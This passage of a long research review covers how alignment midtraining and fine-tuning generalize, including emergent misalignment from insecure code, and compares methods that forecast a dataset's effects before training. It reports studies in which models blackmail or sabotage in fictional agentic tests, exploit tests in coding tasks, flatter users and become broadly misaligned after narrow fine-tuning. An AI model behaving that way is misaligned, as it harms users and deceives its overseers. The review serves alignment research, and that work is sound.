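None of these studies measured extractability. They show that midtraining documents can change what a model learns from the same examples, but not how. The documents may make affordability easier to extract than a connection with America, or Llama may already detect both easily and learn from the documents which one goes with its own preferences.

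A researcher could test this on the two midtrained copies of Llama just before the cheese fine-tuning, using pairs of items in which one is cheaper and pairs in which one is more American. The online code gives a description length for each feature in each copy. If affordability is easier to extract in one copy and American origin in the other, extractability could explain the steering, and a forecaster would have predicted it from the ratios. If the ratio is the same in both copies, any forecast based on it will also be the same, and so wrong for at least one of them.

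The trading experiment hints that the documents do more than make features readable. The prompt states every crew's price, skill and record, so each copy can read them off. In chat, the copy that had switched to the cheapest crew after the 2% of conflicting examples still recited the charter's rules, and claimed to prefer them to profit, about as often as the copy that followed them. Similarly, a probe can read some features from a model whose outputs hardly depend on them. However, a chat answer is a different measure from a description length, and the documents may have made it easier to work out which crew the charter favors, which takes several steps.

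### Effects that fade with later training

Developers usually train a model further after midtraining, and the steering may not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three training runs of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The first run included 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation. The second included as many documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three models then went through the same reasoning training, which used supervised examples and reinforcement learning on math, coding and question answering.

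On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models came out in the expected order. On more distant chat tests, the two midtrained models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On agentic tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs sometimes behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs. OpenAI has no good explanation for this, but suggests that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model.

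The cheese result can still be right, because the cheese chats contain ambiguous behavior that the documents help explain. Rewards for correct math and code leave no comparable choice between the values in OpenAI's two sets of documents. But the fading is a problem for anyone who hopes to set a model's preferences once and then continue training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of documents about compassion for animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

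Baines and colleagues also found that the effect of midtraining depends on the training that follows it. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments. When followed by reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments, without written reasoning, the gain was 8 points and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter's phrases and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. However, they cite an Anthropic experiment in which the effects of documents about its constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

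OpenAI notes that it tried only one kind of document, that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that adding the documents earlier might work better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the source of the documents, found that data added later in training changed the base model's behavior more, although a larger initial effect does not necessarily last longer.

### Neighboring checkpoints

A forecast may fail even if the forecaster measures a model and fine-tunes it soon afterwards. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a little further pretraining can be enough to change the result. The paper compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, from the OLMo 3 and Apertus families.

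In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The prompt acts as an ambiguous training set because "do the sum" and "add one to the last answer" both fit every solved example. OLMo 3 32B got 81% of the final sums right after reading 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The model read only about 1% more text between each of these checkpoints and the next. Its pretraining loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

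The same instability affects fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, then asked each model to say what the function does. They did the same with distances to an unnamed city. Success rose and fell sharply between checkpoints. They also found that fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model broadly misaligned, made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

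Longer post-training also gave different results depending on the starting checkpoint. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their prompt tests and another at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. After the same math training, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After the same general training with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust (53% against 21%) to attacks that start the model's response with the first words of a harmful answer.

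Ordinary training noise does not seem to cause these swings. One further training step hardly changed a checkpoint's answers, even with a large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining may determine which one the model uses. In a small test, they continued pretraining one checkpoint on text selected to favor one side. The model's answers on the sums became stable in the intended direction, whereas random text left them swinging. This intervention on pretraining changed which rule the model followed, but the evidence comes from only one test and one starting checkpoint.

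A forecaster can therefore rely on a description length only for the exact checkpoint that produced it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found large differences in extractability between copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds, and here behavior differs within a single pretraining run. A developer who measures a half-finished model to decide which fine-tuning data to collect could get a forecast that no longer holds when pretraining ends. Measurements of one pair of features are also a poor guide to another. On a test where models must follow flipped labels, the checkpoints that did well on one set of film reviews were only moderately likely to do well on another (correlation 0.43), and the correlation between sentiment and topic tasks was near zero.

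The swings are also a good test of the extractability hypothesis, because neighboring checkpoints are almost the same model. If the order of the description lengths of the sum and the "add one" rule reverses between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, extractability changes with behavior even over this short stretch of training. If the order stays the same, a forecast based on it must be wrong at one of the two checkpoints.

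Wen and colleagues did not measure this, but they tested other predictors, mostly estimates of how complex a model's solution is, such as the number of directions in which its internal activations vary. Average correlations with generalization ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 using the best layer for each measure, but choosing the best layer gives about 0.4 even for a random predictor. Checkpoints that generalized well could score either high or low on complexity.

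## Does alignment training teach the intended concept or one that merely coincides with it?

Researchers made the cheese chats ambiguous on purpose, but ordinary alignment training can be ambiguous by accident. Developers collect answers that show a value they want, such as honesty, and train the model to give more answers like them. The value is the target feature, and anything else the answers have in common is a spurious feature, or proxy, which the model may learn instead.

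*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, asks which of several policies with similar loss a model learns by default. Its author expects a model to learn a policy more easily if the policy can reuse the model's existing internal mechanisms. This resembles the extractability hypothesis, applied to values instead of grammar.

### Honest answers that are also polite

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that would lose money on every sale. The possible answers fall into the same four groups as the sentences about piano teachers.

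| Group | Answer | Honest | Polite | Verdict if only honesty matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both (training) | Thank you for sharing this. I'm afraid you would lose money on each sale. | yes | yes | approve |
| neither (training) | It's fine. Stop bothering me. | no | no | reject |
| s-only | What a wonderful plan! I wouldn't change a thing. | no | yes | reject |
| t-only | You'd lose money on every sale. Bad plan. | yes | no | approve |

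If the trainer approves only answers that are honest and polite, and rejects only answers that are dishonest and rude, politeness explains the verdicts as well as honesty does. An experimenter can find out which one the model learned by checking whether it gives a higher probability to a flattering lie or a blunt truth. The s-only rate is the share of training examples that are polite lies the trainer rejected.

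Politeness is probably the easier feature to extract, because it shows in phrases like "thank you", while honesty depends on what is wrong with the plan. If so, the extractability hypothesis predicts that the trainer needs many examples in which a lie is rejected. Length could be an even easier proxy if the honest answers tend to be longer.

Developers often train on approved answers alone. Such a training set can't contain a polite lie marked as wrong, so the only possible counterexamples are t-only answers, such as blunt truths.

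### Training on cases that resemble the test

A model can also learn a narrower version of the intended value. The clearest evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic assistant model, in three fictional scenarios like the email-agent one above, where a model can reach its goal by an unethical act such as blackmail. They measured how often it did so, then tried several kinds of additional training.

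| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant avoids the unethical act | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of the previous kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

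Every answer in the second row showed the right behavior in a situation much like the test, yet the misbehavior rate fell by only seven points. Better answers brought it close to zero, but training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice scored best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behavior. Its training data resembled the tests much less, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it.

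In terms of the four groups, the target is to act ethically in general, and the proxy is to resist the temptation in scenarios built like the tests. Resisting the temptation is itself ethical, so s-only examples are impossible here, and adding more scenarios of the same kind gives no evidence against the proxy. Only t-only examples can provide that evidence. The advice data consist of such examples, since they show ethical judgment with no temptation for the assistant. Because s-only examples cannot exist when the proxy is a special case of the target, the s-only threshold that Lovering and colleagues measured does not exist for such a proxy.

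However, the comparison changes more than the kind of situation, because Claude also rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting step, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. The quality of the answers evidently mattered a lot, and the experiment can't fully separate its effect from that of the choice of situation.

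Two other results suggest that Claude's good behavior had become tied to incidental features of its training. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Separately, nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests require tool use. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the harmful requests used in reinforcement learning. Although the tools were of no use for these requests, the model improved faster on the tests. One interpretation is that the absence of tools had become a cue for good behavior, and the new prompts broke that link.

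Training against one failure sometimes has broader effects. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception. Anthropic reports that the best method against deception also made the model safer in an audit with multi-turn conversations and worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But audits only approximate real use, and the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

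### Narrow data that teach a broad trait

The opposite can happen too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

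The insecure code training set is ambiguous because "write insecure code" and "act maliciously" both fit every example. Only the model's answers on other subjects can show which one it learned. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same code presented as material for a security course, and misalignment largely disappeared. This is what we would expect if the model had been learning about the assistant's intentions, since writing insecure code for a teacher isn't malicious.

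Neither the trait nor the data has to be harmful. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a later paper from the same group, treats emergent misalignment as one case of a general tendency for models to extend an unfamiliar behavior far beyond the narrow setting where they learned it.

Nadaf looked for the broad trait in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the model's internal states gave four directions for each of four subjects, and those for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions. When he removed these directions from the internal states throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, the model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 27.7% when he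 left them in. Removing random directions made no difference.

These results suggest that fine-tuning uses a distinction between reckless and careful speakers that the model already represents. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior it was trained on, so the experiment did not produce a model that is harmful on only one subject.

### Comparing the narrow and the general solution

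Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared two solutions to the same harmful-advice data, a narrow one that gives bad advice only on the subject of the training data and a general one that is misaligned everywhere. They measured each solution's efficiency, meaning the training loss it reaches for a given size of weight change, and its stability, meaning how well it holds up when disturbed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that both measures indicated the general solution is much easier to reach.

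The variational code makes it possible to compare these measures with description length. Suppose the receiver already has the pretrained model, so that only the weight change Δ needs encoding. The prior for each weight's change is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ. Near the solution, the total training loss rises by ½h·d² when a weight moves by d, so h is large for weights that must be exact. The sender can then leave each weight imprecise by an amount s, and the total code is shortest when 1/s² = 1/σ² + h. Its length in nats is

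$$L \approx C(\Delta) + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\big(1 + h_i\sigma^2\big)$$

where C(Δ) is the total training loss. Efficiency concerns the first two terms, since a solution that reaches the same loss with a smaller weight change has a shorter code. Stability, if the disturbance is a small change to the weights, concerns the third, because a solution that tolerates imprecise weights needs fewer bits to describe.

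In an invented example with σ = 1, both solutions reach a loss of 100 nats, and each depends on ten weights.

| Solution | Loss | Squared size of weight change | Curvature h of each weight | Cost of size | Cost of precision | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 108.9 |
| Narrow | 100 | 36 | 24 | 18.0 | 16.1 | 134.1 |

The solutions have the same training loss, but the code for the general one is 25 nats (about 36 bits) shorter. Like relative extractability, this comparison measures how much information a pretrained model needs to learn a given rule.

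Measuring description length requires only labeled examples of a feature and a few short training runs, while comparing efficiency and stability requires two finished solutions to the actual fine-tuning data. A researcher must therefore first find the narrow solution, which ordinary training may never produce, so the comparison is more useful for explaining a model's preference than for predicting it.

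Efficiency and stability can compare rules even on data where the rules agree completely. An online code for the training labels would be the same for all of these rules. Harmful advice also has no obvious label that distinguishes "malicious" from "bad at medicine".

Unlike an online code, efficiency doesn't measure how many examples a model needs, and it can change even when the network's outputs don't. In a network with ReLU activations, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every output the same but changes the size of the weights. An online code is computed from the network's predictions, so this rescaling doesn't affect it directly, though it may affect later training and therefore later predictions.

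Zhang and colleagues tested indirectly whether ordinary training can find a narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or moved in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also gave better-aligned answers. The largest alignment gap in these pairs was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. In most settings, lower training loss went with more misalignment. A narrow solution may still exist, but changing the learning rate was not enough to reach it.

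Nadaf found that the weight directions carrying the misaligned trait had about seven times the curvature of random ones. He measured this around the model before harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict the stability result, which describes the harmful solution itself. The high curvature may even help make the general solution efficient, because a small move along these directions changes behavior a lot.

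### How much depends on the model and the data

The general solution does not win everywhere. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, using the same training settings. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

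$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves.

Averaged over behaviors and datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the prompts alone did not cause the changes. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also dropped 6.7 points on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen3.8's low score may be due to its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method left 48 of its 64 layers partly unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't rule out differences between seeds.

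Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original dataset, produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions when averaged over the eight models, but it did raise the discrimination score by 0.18. Nadaf also found that insecure code did not produce more misaligned answers than its educational version in Qwen2.5-14B. The rates were 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version.

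The first step of training moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more on insecure code than on the educational version, but ordinary chat moved it even further. Some of the checkpoints that Wen and colleagues compared became safer after the same insecure-code training. Together, these results make it hard to treat a preference for the general solution as a fixed property of language models.

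The form of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as requests for advice, without changing the content. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions in every model they tried, by 52.5% on average. "Answers to people's questions" may therefore be part of what the models learned. The paper's measure of similarity between test questions and training data, which also serves as a forecast, fits that interpretation.

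They also asked whether different datasets cause the same internal change. For each fine-tuned model, they found the direction in its internal states that separates misaligned from aligned answers. In OLMo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. There may therefore be several general solutions, and an efficiency measured on medical advice may not apply to code.

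The format of harmful examples can affect a model's behavior even when its weights don't change. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful advice into a prompt, either as demonstrations of how to answer or as documents. The assistant's text was identical. With financial advice, 32.4% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.7% after documents. With sports advice, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. A model can evidently read harmful text without adopting the behavior, so counting the harmful examples in a prompt would not show whether the model will adopt it.

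Some of the misalignment may also come from lost safety training. Zhang and colleagues point out that later fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier. They fine-tuned models on real chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, although they contain no obvious harmful trait to generalize. This mechanism is different from a choice between two features, and neither description length nor efficiency would measure it.

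### Narrow fine-tuning as a model of ordinary training

Most of these experiments train on only one kind of example, which may distort the result. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them trained on harmful advice. It compared each model's internal states with those of the original model on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's internal states as it answered unrelated prompts made it write text like its training data. A model trained on risky financial advice, for instance, then answered a request for a clean joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

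An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. The paper attributes the traces to overfitting, because all the examples in each training set share one subject. Removing the average difference made the models do worse on their own training data and better on unrelated text.

A property shared by every training example can't help a model tell examples apart, so it falls outside the four-way split, yet it changed these models' internal states even on unrelated text. Some of the apparent breadth of a narrowly trained trait could come from a constant shift of this kind, which affects every answer, rather than from the model relying on a general concept. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these changes, but it sometimes also kept the model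 from fully learning what the experimenters wanted to teach. Developers' usual alignment training covers many subjects at once, so the paper warns against treating narrow fine-tunes as realistic examples of it.

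## How accurately can the effects of alignment data be forecast before training?

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned a model before finding out what it would learn. In 2026, several groups tried to forecast the outcome before training. Some had a language model read the training data, and others measured how the model's internal states responded to the data before fine-tuning. Most of these forecasts beat guessing, but they predict different things, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

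### Reading the data

The simplest way to forecast a dataset's effects is to have someone read the training examples. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers correctly guessed what side effect a dataset would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 86% for a frontier model and 50% for random guessing.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as sycophancy, and asks how likely the fine-tuning is to clearly increase that failure mode. To find the answers, they fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for each of 16 failure modes with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned option. They reserved the five most capable models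 and some of the datasets for the final test.

The main score is the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure mode increased than to a random one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Frontier models that simply read 100 training examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

The best system scored 0.801. In this system, a language model searches the whole dataset and writes a short report on its harmful patterns. From the report, a model scores how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

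- the score for the failure mode in question
- the highest score for any failure mode
- how often this failure mode increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how often the target model already shows it

The regression also makes the probabilities more accurate. Chen and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The failure mode increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. The regression scored 0.134. When they gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol in a prompt, its AUROC was nearly as good (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22%.

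Of the two scores that come from reading the data, the regression relies almost entirely on the highest one, which is the same for every failure mode. The system therefore seems to predict mainly that a dataset will cause harm. It predicts the kind of harm largely from how common each kind is after fine-tuning in general.

A forecast about multiple-choice answers may also not hold for conversations. Chen and colleagues used their system to filter suspicious examples out of UltraChat, a real collection of training chats. On multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased least with the filtered data for all four models, with a tie for one of them. In automated audits of GPT-4.1 in open conversation, misalignment increased by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped.

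### Asking the model itself

Chen and colleagues asked each target model to forecast how training would change it, and the AUROC was 0.448, slightly below chance. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

Another way to forecast the effects is to put some of the training examples in the prompt and see how the model then answers other questions. This doesn't predict emergent misalignment from insecure code, because models become misaligned after fine-tuning on the code but not after reading it in a prompt. The method sometimes works, as with the eight demonstrations of bad financial advice described earlier, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand whether it will work for a new dataset.

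Researchers have tried to close this gap by training a model to predict how it would answer after fine-tuning. The prompt contains examples of bad advice on one subject, such as careers, followed by a question about another, such as finance. The correct output is the answer that a copy of the model gave after fine-tuning on the career advice. They used 50 subjects for training and another 50 for testing. A 4-billion-parameter model predicted the rate of harmful answers on new subjects better than simple baselines did, but a half-billion-parameter model did not. However, it isn't very surprising that bad career advice leads to bad financial advice, and the method has not yet been shown to work on cases that people could not have guessed.

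### Adding the data's average to the model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate training in a different way. They run the untrained model on the training examples and average its hidden states (its internal vectors) at the last token of each example, layer by layer. They then ask the model test questions and add this average, $h^{(l)}$, to its activations at each layer:

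$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

The number α sets how strongly the data influence the answers. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior, measured without changing any weights.

The main test uses data with a hidden preference. For example, a model told to love pandas wrote lists of numbers that never mention pandas, and a model fine-tuned on these lists still named pandas as its favorite animal more often. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

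| Preference hidden in the data | Before training | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but far too small, and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the fall probably had little to do with the hidden preference.

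The good forecasts are less impressive because of how Wang and colleagues chose α. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, aiming for the largest value that brought out the behavior while the model still wrote coherent text. This favors forecasting an increase in the behavior, so the method could hardly have predicted the fall for New York. A developer using it on a new dataset would also have no outcome to check the choice of α against.

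Wang and colleagues set a forecast to zero if it differed from the untrained model's rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. Many of the zeros they report for ordinary data and competing methods may therefore mean only that there was no clear change.

They also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would comply with harmful requests after training on four harmless-looking or insecure datasets. The rate was 40.75% before training, and fine-tuning raised it by 1 to 7 points. The forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 points for predicting no change. Forecasting took about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 1,700 to 2,500 seconds.

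### Comparing vectors for values

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how training a model on one value changes its behavior on others. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise is tempting. They could collect enough training data for 49 of them.

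They trained four base models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from Qwen3, separately on each of the 49 values, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred of two answers more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each of the eight combinations of model and method gave a table of effects, with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested ones.

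To measure the effects, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A judge model scored how well each response served a given value, and the average over scenarios is the model's adherence to that value, between 0 and 1. If adherence to the tested value $v_2$ is $a$ before training on $v_1$ and $a'$ afterwards, the steerability score is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

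A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so it scores 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5. The first line is the formula that Domingues and colleagues used for misbehavior. The second line keeps the score from falling below −1. With the first line alone, a fall from 0.95 to 0.64 would score −6.2, and a few such cases would distort the table.

To forecast these scores, Liu and colleagues represent each value as a vector and calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors for $v_1$ and $v_2$. They have the model write answers that support the value and answers that oppose it, and get a vector from these in one of three ways:

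- **Activation differences.** They average the model's activations on the supporting answers and subtract the average on the opposing ones. These are the persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The layer is the one where adding the vector steers the model's behavior most strongly.
- **Gradients.** They calculate how a small change in the activations would change the DPO loss if the supporting answer were preferred. The average over all answers estimates the direction in which training would push the model.
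- **Weight differences.** They fine-tune one copy of the model on the supporting answers and another on the opposing ones, and subtract the weights. This takes some training, though not on the dataset whose effects they want to forecast.

The best forecasts used activations and had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Forecasts based on text embeddings of each value's written description had a correlation of only 0.05, so two values can have similar descriptions and still have little effect on each other. Similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot capture differences in effect between the two directions. For example, training on honesty may affect bluntness more than training on bluntness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any symmetric forecast to a correlation of about 0.89.

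The effects measured in another model are a harder baseline for the vectors. The effects in two models had an average rank correlation of 0.76. When both models had the same kind of training, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.94, even between a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with about 30 billion. A developer who can fine-tune a small model on the data would therefore get a much better forecast for a large one than the vectors give. However, part of this agreement may come from values that rise after almost any training, and predicting those rises is less useful.

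The correlation between supervised fine-tuning and DPO was only 0.58 to 0.69. A persona vector contains no information about the training method, so one forecast can't fit both methods equally well.

The vectors also helped with predictions about sets of values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values and tested whether each model kept to its values after a planted message that violated them. Models trained on sets with more similar vectors kept to their values better (rank correlation 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions did not predict how well the models did.

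### Counting features in preference data

The highest score comes from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, and grouped features that tend to be active together. If a group was active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, they forecast that DPO would make it active more often in the model's answers.

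Comparing the model's answers before and after DPO showed that the forecast explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). A version that forecasts changes for each kind of prompt explained 58%. Many kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, which is too little to change the model's behavior much.

The test prompts came from Dolci itself, and the changes were measured with the same features used in the forecast. An R² of 0.9 therefore shows that the method can forecast how the model will change on prompts like the training prompts, but not that it can forecast emergent misalignment, which is a change on prompts unlike them.

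The forecasts revealed behaviors that a developer would probably not have tested for. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the method, reports that sycophancy stayed about the same overall but rose when users asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Some preferred answers in Dolci also complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and the model became less safe after DPO. As a check, the researchers planted references to goblins in part of the data, which made the model mention goblins in about half of its answers. Goodfire reports that the method found the planted references, but this is easier than finding an unknown problem because the researchers knew what was in the data.

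### Rules for how far a trait spreads

Two other studies forecast how far a trait will spread once a model learns it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice or excessive flattery in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For a given pair of domains, the results fell close to one line:

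$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave bad advice on 50% of medical questions would give it on about 31% of questions in the other domain. If it gave bad advice on 90% of medical questions, the rate in the other domain would be about 61%.

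For 14 pairs of domains, a line fitted to all five models together had an R² of at least 0.9. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for bad advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which carried bad advice over from extreme sports to medicine much less than the other models did (a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66).

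Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so the trait spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Updating only the last three layers lowered the slope for bad advice. The rule requires the trait's rate in the trained domain, which has to be measured after training, so it can't forecast the effects of data beforehand. It can replace many tests of a finished model with one, if someone has already fitted the line for that trait and those domains.

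In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behavior learned under one system prompt also appears under others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or exploiting tests in coding tasks, each under 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. Narrowness is the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

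The predictor uses only the model before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues averaged its activations on 10,000 web texts with each system prompt in place, then measured how far this average was from the average with no special prompt, which represents the model's default persona. The further away the training prompt was, the narrower the behavior stayed, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. (The abstract states the relation the wrong way round, with similarity in place of distance.)

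The researchers also tested the predictor, the prompt's distance, by changing it. They reduced a "playful" prompt's distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014 by training a model to answer under that prompt as it does by default. When they then taught the model to flatter under the playful prompt, narrowness was 5.6 points instead of 26.0. For exploiting tests, it was −0.1 instead of 18.5, and for goblins, 51.3 instead of 61.9. These results support the idea that distance affects narrowness, although the size of the effect varied a lot between behaviors. Training the model to answer under the playful prompt as it does under other special prompts also broadened the behaviors, usually by less.

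### The scores side by side

| Method | What the forecaster needs | What it forecasts | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data and combining four numbers (Chen and colleagues) | The data, results of other fine-tuning runs, and the model's answers before training | Whether a failure mode will increase | AUROC 0.801 | 0.48 to 0.65 for frontier models asked directly |
| Adding the data's average activation (Wang and colleagues) | The data and the model's activations | How often a behavior will appear | Pandas 25.8% (actual 30.0%), Reagan 22.0% (actual 98.4%) | 13.4% and 9.4% before training |
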